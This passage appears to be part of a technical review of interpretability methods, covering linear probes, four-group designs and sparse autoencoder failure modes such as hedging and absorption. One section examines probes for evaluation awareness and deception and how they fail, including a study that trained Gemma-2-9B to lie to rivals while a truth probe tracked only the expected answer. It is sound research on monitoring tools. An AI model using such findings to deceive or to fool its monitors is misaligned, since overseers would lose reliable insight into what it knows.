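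Even without labels, the distribution of readouts along a direction can help distinguish a single feature from a mixture. Suppose a layer has 100 features at right angles to each other, each active with value 1 on 1% of texts. The readout along one feature's direction is 0 on 99% of texts and 1 on the rest. Along an equal mixture of all 100, it is 0 on 37% of texts, 0.1 on another 37%, and higher on the remaining 26%. Probe readouts on real models often look more like the mixture, with clearly nonzero values on most tokens. The probe may be combining many features, but a single feature that is nearly always active to some degree would give similar readouts.

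### One direction, several apparent meanings

The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of range. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and listed the sentences with the highest readouts along various directions in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

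This neuron was typical. Two people looked at each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A clear theme in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a direction is a feature, since a random direction is about as likely to have one.

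Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the activations are arranged. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so the most extreme points in any direction lie in different places for different collections. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the few points at the edge of a region tend to resemble each other. Some of the patterns came from the annotators, who differed greatly in how readily they found patterns.

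Researchers found some directions with a consistent meaning. They sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five bands by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any one collection, this held for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs. It held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than the rate expected by chance, which is below one in a million. A trend that recurs across several collections is thus much stronger evidence of a consistent meaning than a list of top sentences from one collection.

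### Sums, unions and conjunctions

The four-group design also distinguishes between kinds of combination that share the same top examples. The table gives idealised readouts for two properties, A and B.

| The direction responds to | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A union (A or B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A conjunction (A and B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
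| An exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". They searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word in other contexts, and found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. No weighted sum of a "social" feature and a "security" feature would respond this way, so the layer must have computed something about the pair.

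But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one of them, 16 of the 20 most strongly activating examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Three neurons from one layer all responded to "social security", but their other phrases differed. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. In this case, the combination "social security" has its own direction, spread over several neurons that each respond to other phrases too.

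A probe that needs several neurons is ambiguous. For example, "is an athlete" could be one feature spread over several neurons, or a union of neurons for separate sports. Gurnee and colleagues could tell these apart by checking which neurons were active together, since a footballer activates only one of the sport neurons. This check doesn't work for a conjunction such as "living female footballer", because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football" would all be active together, just as they would if they jointly stored a single feature. Testing texts with one of the properties at a time would distinguish the two cases, because a separate neuron for "female" should also respond to women who play no sport.

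The four-group design can't distinguish a sum from a union when two properties never occur together, like two breeds of dog. The group with both properties is then empty, so nobody can compute a contrast, and the sum and the union give identical readouts on all existing texts.

A neuron can get a high summary score for detecting one property and still respond to others. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in a random sample of other text to affect the score. The texts without the property need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. If a probe for politicians is trained on politicians' names and random words, it may find a feature for people in general.

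### Leaving out whole groups

A candidate feature for a quantity such as latitude can be a mixture of many yes/no features. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined this possibility in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained linear probes on Llama-2 models' activations for place names, and the probes predicted the places' coordinates well. But the models might have had no latitude feature. If each country had its own feature, a probe could weight each country's feature by the country's latitude and add up the results.

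Randomly splitting places into training and test sets can't show whether a probe reads a latitude feature or combines country features, because every country appears in both sets. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left all of a country's places out of the training data and tested the probe on them. If the layer has only country features, at right angles to each other, a probe trained without France has no weight for it. The probe would put Paris at the average latitude of the training places, and would do the same with Santiago if Chile were left out. If the layer has a latitude feature, the probe should put both cities at the right latitude.

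The result fell between these predictions. The probes did worse on countries left out of training, but still clearly better than chance. They placed locations in those countries roughly correctly relative to others, but got the coordinates wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a real spatial feature. A layer with features for larger regions, such as "in Western Europe", could also produce this result, because the probe would then put Paris somewhere near Madrid and Berlin. Ruling that out would require leaving out whole regions as well, and there would always be a larger grouping left to test.

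### Evaluation or exam format

AI safety researchers train probes to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. They usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose with a four-group design on Llama-3.1-8B.

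The evaluation prompts were standard benchmark questions and the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark. The deployment prompts were requests users had sent to a chatbot, and similar requests that another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests of similar length, and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as an evaluation at layer 24.

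| Training data | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the exam layout. It misclassified nearly all the requests rewritten in that layout as evaluations and missed every line of benchmark dialogue. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect. The results were nearly the same at the other layers.

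It is less clear what the probe trained on all four groups learned. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this training as recovering a genuine signal of context. But both deployment groups came from one collection of chatbot conversations and both evaluation groups came from benchmarks, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. Since these prompts act as a group left out of training, a general evaluation feature should respond to at least some of them if the model recognises them as tests. The model may not recognise them, because they look like harmful requests from real users, but the result gives little support to a general feature.

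### Truth or the expected answer

Deception probes have a similar problem, since they may respond to falsehood or framing instead of an intention to deceive. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested published deception probes on harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, a medieval peasant's beliefs, and an actor's lines. The probes often classified these as deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some probes called deception probes were trained on the kind of data used for lie detectors.

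*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the problem in a game where the right labels are known. The model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for which answer, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies is also a probe for the expected answer.

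Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to always lie to rivals. In the last layer, the truth probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, so it almost always ranked a true 0 above a true 1. The same readout predicted the expected answer with an AUROC of 0.994, which suggests that the probe was reading something closer to the expected answer than to the truth. This result could be mistaken for the model hiding what it knows. The layer still contained information about the true bit, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for it in all three training runs.

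The true bit is the exclusive-or of the expected answer and the listener's role, so no weighted sum of those two features could serve as a truth probe for both kinds of listener. The mixed probe's success therefore suggests that the layer contains information beyond those two features. But Jayabahu reports the score only for rivals, where a probe could score 1.000 by inverting the expected answer, and did not keep the matching scores for allies. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples. And because the prompt states the true bit, the probe may be reading a copy that the model has kept.

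The probes trained on allies did not always fail. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one set of instructions with a new probe trained on another, and tested both on the second set. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.986 on rivals and the other 0.080. A perfect score on the two ally groups therefore did not show how a probe would score on the two rival groups.

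## How sparse autoencoders mix features

The residual test and the four-group design both depend on a list of suspected neighbours, and an unlisted neighbour can spoil either one. A sparse autoencoder needs no list, because it learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. But training can produce latents that blend features, even when the activations are exact sums of separate features. A researcher therefore can't determine whether "French cooking" is a true feature just by checking whether it has its own latent.

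### What training minimises

Each latent has two directions. The autoencoder reads the latent's value along u and adds that value back along d, so u works like a probe and d like a feature direction:

aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here aᵢ is the activation value of latent i, ĥ is the rebuilt activation vector, b is a constant vector, and cᵢ sets how large the readout must be before the latent becomes active. Each d has length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

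|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Many newer designs set the L0 directly instead of using this penalty. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest activation values for each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest values across a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another.

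Neither term refers to the network's features. Training therefore favours a blend of features whenever the blend lowers the total.

### Hedging

Suppose a layer has a direction e₁ for animals and a direction e₂ for dogs, at right angles to each other. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so its vector is e₁ + e₂, while a text about any other animal has the vector e₁. One in five animal texts is about a dog. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, which reads and adds along the same direction, these are the squared errors for two choices of direction (leaving out the constants b and c):

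| Latent's direction | Error, other animals | Error, dogs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.97e₁ + 0.23e₂ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The second direction gives the lowest average error possible with one latent, so training should find it, even though it isn't the direction of any feature in the layer. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They trained a one-latent autoencoder on artificial data with the same proportions. The latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first, close to the 0.24 ratio in this example. Elhage and colleagues' small networks merged linked features for a similar reason, but here the layer still stores both features and only the dictionary merges them.

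A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the second feature from the latent, because the latent was already active on every input that contained that feature. The penalty did help when the second feature appeared on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. In that case, mixing the features made the latent active on extra inputs, and a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. When Chanin and colleagues swapped the two percentages, the latent took in a negative amount of the second feature, and no penalty helped. With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both of these correlated features correctly.

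Chanin and colleagues think that even very large dictionaries have fewer latents than a language model has features, though nobody knows how many features that is. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part, and the old latent's direction should change along the new one. They measured how much of the change lay in the span of the new latents, then subtracted the amount that lay in the span of 64 random directions. They also continued training the original autoencoder on the same text, to discount changes that would have happened anyway.

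The result was far higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, as hedging predicts, but it stayed above zero even at 65,536 latents. The random directions may be too weak a baseline, because ordinary drift during training and the new latents probably both follow the directions in which activations vary most. Some of the small excess in the largest dictionaries could therefore be drift.

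### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it allows too few latents to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial activations from five features at right angles to each other. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input (a true L0 of 2.0). One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2.0 learned all five features exactly.

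They then set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any mixing had to come from training. The latent for each of the four other features gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of the other three. With a correlation of −0.4, this component was negative. The features did not mix when they were uncorrelated. Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and with the gap between the chosen L0 and the true one.

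The French cooking example shows how a limit on active latents can make them mix features. Suppose the mixture account is true, the four kinds of text are equally common, and the dictionary has two latents, only one of which can be active on each text. If the latents match French and cooking, the error is 0 on texts with one property and 1 on texts with both, because the reconstruction leaves out either e₁ or e₂. Turning the French latent 5 degrees towards cooking increases the error by 0.008 on other French texts and reduces it by 0.17 on French cooking texts. At 32 degrees, the two errors are 0.28 and 0.10, so their sum falls from 1 to 0.38.

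Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training won't settle on it from any starting point. Their two-feature proof, like this example, limits each input to one latent and omits the constant b. In that setting, features mix if they ever occur together. In the simulations, where the limit applied to the average over many inputs, the mixing depended on how the features were correlated.

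In a language model, almost any two subjects are correlated, often negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. A researcher who uses such latents as the neighbours in a residual test will subtract the wrong directions.

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but this can favour the wrong dictionary. In a larger simulation with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. An L0 that was too high also mixed features, but it left many latents correct, while one that was too low damaged them all. Lowering the L0 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it to 11 from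 a low start left many latents wrong.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train autoencoders at a range of L0 values and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions in each. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest where the latents mix features least. In the simulations, the minimum was at the true L0, and it stayed close to that value when 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

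They repeated this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with dictionaries of 32,768 latents. The average cosine rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse.

In the simulations, a low L0 clearly caused mixing, but the figure of 200 is less certain. In the Gemma layer, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, and the researchers recommend the measure only for ruling out values that are far too low, not for finding an exact optimum. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, it was 7.6 instead of 11, and even at that value the latents contained parts of the features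 that had no latent. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Absorption

A dictionary with enough latents for both animals and dogs can rebuild every text exactly in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent reads along | e₁ | e₁ − e₂ |
| Animal latent adds | e₁ | e₁ |
| Dog latent reads along | e₂ | √2 e₂ |
| Dog latent adds | e₂ | (e₁ + e₂)/√2 |
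| Active on a text about another animal | animal at 1 | animal at 1 |
| Active on a text about a dog | animal at 1, dog at 1 | dog at 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the animal latent's readout for a dog text is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent stays off. The dog latent supplies both the animal direction and the dog direction. Each dog text therefore activates one latent instead of two, which lowers the average number of active latents per animal text from 1.2 to 1. The sum of the activation values on a dog text also falls from 2 to 1.41. The second dictionary is therefore sparser by both measures, and both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error.

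Researchers call this absorption. The dog latent's direction is an equal mixture of two features, and the animal latent looks like an animal detector that inexplicably fails on dogs. A researcher who relied on this dictionary might conclude that the layer has no general animal feature. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script may be a real example of absorption, since a different latent fired in its place on the prefix meaning "the".

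A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, because it has more specific latents that can fire in place of a general one. The two problems also affect u and d differently. A hedged latent contains the same mixture in u and d, while in the absorbed dictionary the cosine between u and d is 0.71 for both latents.

### Measuring absorption

David Chanin and others first described absorption in 2024, using the first letters of words. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" failed to activate on certain words starting with S.

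Zhang and colleagues tried to predict when absorption should happen, but they use the word for something different. In their sense, a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapses into one shared "fruit" direction. They give each member the direction v + αr, where v is the family's shared direction and r is a direction of length 1 that belongs to that member alone. Each active latent costs a fixed amount λ. If a text mentions k members, there are two simple ways to encode it:

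- k member latents: no error, so the total cost is λk.
- One family latent: the members' own parts are lost, so the total cost is λ + α²k.

The family latent gives a lower loss than the member latents when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. If a text mentions just one member, the member latent always gives a lower loss, because it has the same sparsity penalty as the family latent and leaves no error. This is why the dog latent took over in the example above.

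Zhang and colleagues tested the formula using 50 families of nouns from WordNet and a published autoencoder for layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they estimated the threshold and measured the share of members that had the same most active latent. Families with higher thresholds should share a latent less often, so before the test the researchers registered that success would require a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two measures. The correlation was +0.41. Two further runs, on another part of the same model and on the larger Pythia-410m, gave +0.12 and +0.49.

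They attribute much of the failure to family size. In a family of four whose members share nothing, the most common latent accounts for about 25% of members, compared with 10% in a family of ten. Their estimate of the threshold, which used family size in place of k, is also higher for small families, so the two quantities rise together for a reason unrelated to absorption. After they subtracted the chance level, the correlations were close to zero, so the results no longer count against the formula, but they don't support it either.

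They then developed another statistic, which compares how well the autoencoder's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its members. They settled on the method before applying it to new families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, controlling for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave as strong a correlation in either layer. This is reasonable evidence that the dictionary reflects the families' structure. But it comes from one small model, the two layers needed different ways of computing the shared direction, and the random groups differed from the real ones in word frequency and several other respects. The statistic also doesn't measure how often a latent skips words that it should respond to, which was the original problem.

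Zhang and colleagues also rule out hedging as an explanation because u and d had a median cosine of 0.94 in the latents they checked. They describe hedging as a mismatch between u and d, but Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects both directions alike. A high cosine is therefore better evidence against absorption of the first-letter kind than against hedging.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

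The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. It orders its latents and trains nested groups of them, from the first few up to the full dictionary, so that each group can rebuild the activations on its own. Training minimises the sum of the groups' errors.

Suppose the first level contains only the animal latent. If that latent stays off for dogs, the first level reconstructs nothing of a dog text, so the squared error is 2 for each dog text and averages 0.40 per animal text. If the latent stays on and adds e₁, the average is 0.20, so absorption now increases the error. But the hedged direction 0.97e₁ + 0.23e₂ still gives the lowest average error at that level, 0.15. The first level is in effect a very small autoencoder, and like any other small one, it mixes some of e₂ into the animal latent.

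Chanin and colleagues say that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Changing how much each level counts in the sum improved the balance but eliminated neither problem.

SAEBench is a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that, on these tests, Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had substantially less absorption than other designs and rebuilt the activations about as well. They were also best or nearly best at isolating concepts in a few latents. Their latents could still be redundant or hard to interpret, and could change from one training run to the next.

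Martin-Linares and Ling try to keep only the dependable latents. They train a Matryoshka autoencoder, select the early latents that matter most for the model's next-word predictions, and train again with those latents' reading directions fixed. After seven rounds with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, 197 had survived both of the last two selections. New autoencoders built around these did better on several SAEBench measures. Usefulness to the model is a more relevant criterion than sparsity, but a hedged latent can also be useful, so surviving selection doesn't show that a latent is a single feature.

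### Good reconstruction without the right features

Correcting the dictionary size and the L0 may not be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features were independent, so no correlations could cause hedging, and the autoencoders had the correct number of latents and L0.

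When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders did similarly badly. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained the information needed to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

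This seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations, in which the correct L0 was enough to recover every feature. But their main simulations had fewer features than dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues had 32 features per dimension. Nobody knows which is closer to a real layer. Measuring explained variance would not settle this, since it was about the same for dictionaries that recovered 7% and 43% of the features.

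### Random networks and random directions

The correct features of a language model are unknown, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. They can test a score by computing it on a model that should contain no learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They replaced the trained parameters with random ones of similar size, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions.

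To score interpretability, a language model described each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks scored lower at the smallest, as Bricken and colleagues had found earlier in a one-layer model. Measures of reconstruction error were also often similar for trained and random networks.

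Heap and colleagues did find that the trained and random networks differed in how many distinct tokens (words or word pieces) activated each latent. They measured this with entropy, which is low if a latent responds to a single token and high if its activity is spread over many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, where most latents therefore responded to one token or a few.

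These simple latents may describe the random network's activations correctly, because a random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, and a latent for that token is easy to describe in words. When Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by feeding the trained network fresh random numbers for every token, interpretability scores dropped to near chance, but entropy was high. High entropy is therefore a sign of a more abstract latent only if the latent is also interpretable.

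In the experiment mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted the autoencoder. Each latent started with a random d, and training could change d only if its cosine similarity with the starting d stayed at least 0.8. The table compares typical scores for normal and restricted autoencoders.

| Measure | Normal training | Directions kept near random start |
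|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. If the 73,728 starting directions were spread evenly over the layer's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature would have a cosine of about 0.10 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature would raise the cosine to 0.68. The restricted latents can therefore contain a good deal of learned structure. The experiment shows that near-normal scores are possible when most latents match no feature closely, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

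Fully random directions did worse on some measures. With d fixed completely, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. But in one comparison its accuracy at identifying concepts was 0.70, the same as after normal training. This is partly because the interpretability and concept scores use only a latent's activation values, which depend on u, and training could still adjust u. Replacing every d with another direction while keeping the activation values would change neither score.

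Fixing u at random instead lowered the explained variance to 60%, and only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Accuracy at identifying concepts fell only to 0.65, still above the 0.50 expected from guessing. That test picks the best latent for each concept, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some will track the concept by chance.

### A latent offered as evidence

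Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active almost only on French cooking texts. This can happen even if the mixture account is correct, for the same reason that the "blue square" latent arises in the second section. A high interpretability score shows that the latent's activation value tracks French cooking (level L2 on Shi and colleagues' scale), which would be true on either account.

To make the score more informative, the researcher can compare it with the scores of two controls. One is the best "French cooking" latent in an equally large dictionary with random reading directions, and the other is the best such latent in a normal autoencoder trained on a randomised copy of the network. If the controls score as well, the original score is no evidence of anything the network learned. The researcher should also check that the latent responds to many different words, since a latent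 for the token "soufflé" could look like a French cooking latent in a small sample of texts.

A researcher can test for each of the three kinds of mixing. If the latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, its direction should change when the researcher trains a larger dictionary. If the L0 was too low, the direction should change when the researcher retrains with a higher L0, closer to the point where the average cosine stops falling. To test for absorption, the researcher can compare u with d and look at texts where a broader latent, such as one for cooking, is unexpectedly inactive. A latent that passes these tests may still be a sparse, stable combination that later layers never use, which only interventions can test.

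The lack of a French cooking latent is even weaker evidence. In the simulation with rare and common features, three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features, mostly rare ones. French cooking is rarer than either French or cooking, so a dictionary would be likely to leave out a separate feature for it.

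## Whether features break down into a unique set of elements

Calling a latent a mixture assumes that the layer has a correct list of features. The simulations in the previous section had such a list because the researchers wrote it, but nobody knows whether a language model has one. If its activations break down equally well into several sets of elements, "French cooking" could be a mixture in one set and an element in another.

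*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into others. The paper compares eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and concludes that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce a canonical set.

### What larger dictionaries add

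When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several more specific latents often replace one latent from the smaller dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

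Splitting doesn't have to reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of penalty strengths.

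Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to test what the larger dictionaries add. If a latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, inserting it usually reduced the reconstruction error. For instance, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary was only about 0.3. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but we would expect this whether or not a correct list of features exists. Other latents repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had, and some of these resembled several of its latents at once. This looked less like splitting than like the "blue square" problem, in which a dictionary combines features so that fewer latents are active.

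### Splitting Einstein

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 autoencoder. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. It used about four of them to reconstruct each direction and explained 55.47% of the variance among the directions.

Many latents split into meta-latents that made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

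The directions clearly share a lot of structure. By the formula for chance matches given earlier, the four best matches among 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain at most about 8% of a direction's squared length. But at least three arrangements could produce this structure:

- The network has no Einstein feature, and the latent is a sum of science, fame, German and so on.
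- The network has a separate Einstein feature, and the latent has absorbed the features that accompany it in texts.
- The network has an Einstein feature whose own direction overlaps with the direction for science, because the two concepts are related.

Einstein is a mixture in the sense used here only in the first case. The meta-autoencoder can't distinguish the three cases because it has only one meta-latent for every 21 directions, so it can represent almost none of the parts that belong to a single latent. It would find science and German in the Einstein direction whether or not the direction also contained something unique to Einstein.

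The unexplained 45% leaves room for such a part. If a direction consisted of four equal shared parts and one individual part, all at right angles, and the individual part accounted for the whole 45%, it would be 1.8 times as long as each shared part. Some of the 45% is surely poor fit, and Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-autoencoder reconstructs a dictionary's weights without testing activations or interventions. To look for an individual part, a researcher could start by comparing texts about Einstein with texts about Max Planck, another famous German physicist, along the unexplained part of the direction.

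### Different dictionaries from the same data

Uniqueness is easier to test, because the same autoencoder can be trained twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on several language models, with the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the reading directions u and once for the added directions d. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

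Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents. Those trained on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one still appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. A researcher who found the first latent in one run and took it for a feature would not have found it in the other run.

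Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between two GPT-2 dictionaries of only 3,072 latents, using a looser criterion that compared only the added directions.

Low agreement between latents can hide agreement about the space they span. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

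(2, 2, −1)/3,  (−1, 2, 2)/3,  (2, −1, 2)/3

The second three directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same three dimensions. But no direction from one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction from the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of them match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent in real autoencoders was to reappear in an independent run. Unstable latents did not reappear individually, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output, while unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

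This considerably narrows the case against a unique list. The layer may have a stable core of features, along with regions where several sets of directions fit about equally well. If a candidate direction lies in one of those regions, the layer alone may not determine whether it is an element or a mixture.

### Training against decomposable latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent decomposable latents from forming. The method trains a main autoencoder and a meta-autoencoder in alternation, ten steps of the first and then five of the second. The meta-autoencoder keeps learning to rebuild the main one's directions, and the main one pays a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild. For latent i, the penalty is

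pᵢ = exp(−|dᵢ − d̂ᵢ|² / σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a very bad one. The main autoencoder minimises its usual loss plus λ₂ times the average penalty.

Levinson trained this on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. One measure was φ, the correlation between two latents' being active, averaged in absolute value over all pairs. The other was a "fuzzing" score, which runs from −1 to 1. A language model reads a description of a latent and has to tell a real example from an altered one. These are the results for the best of nine settings:

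| Measure | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute φ | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Average fuzzing score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
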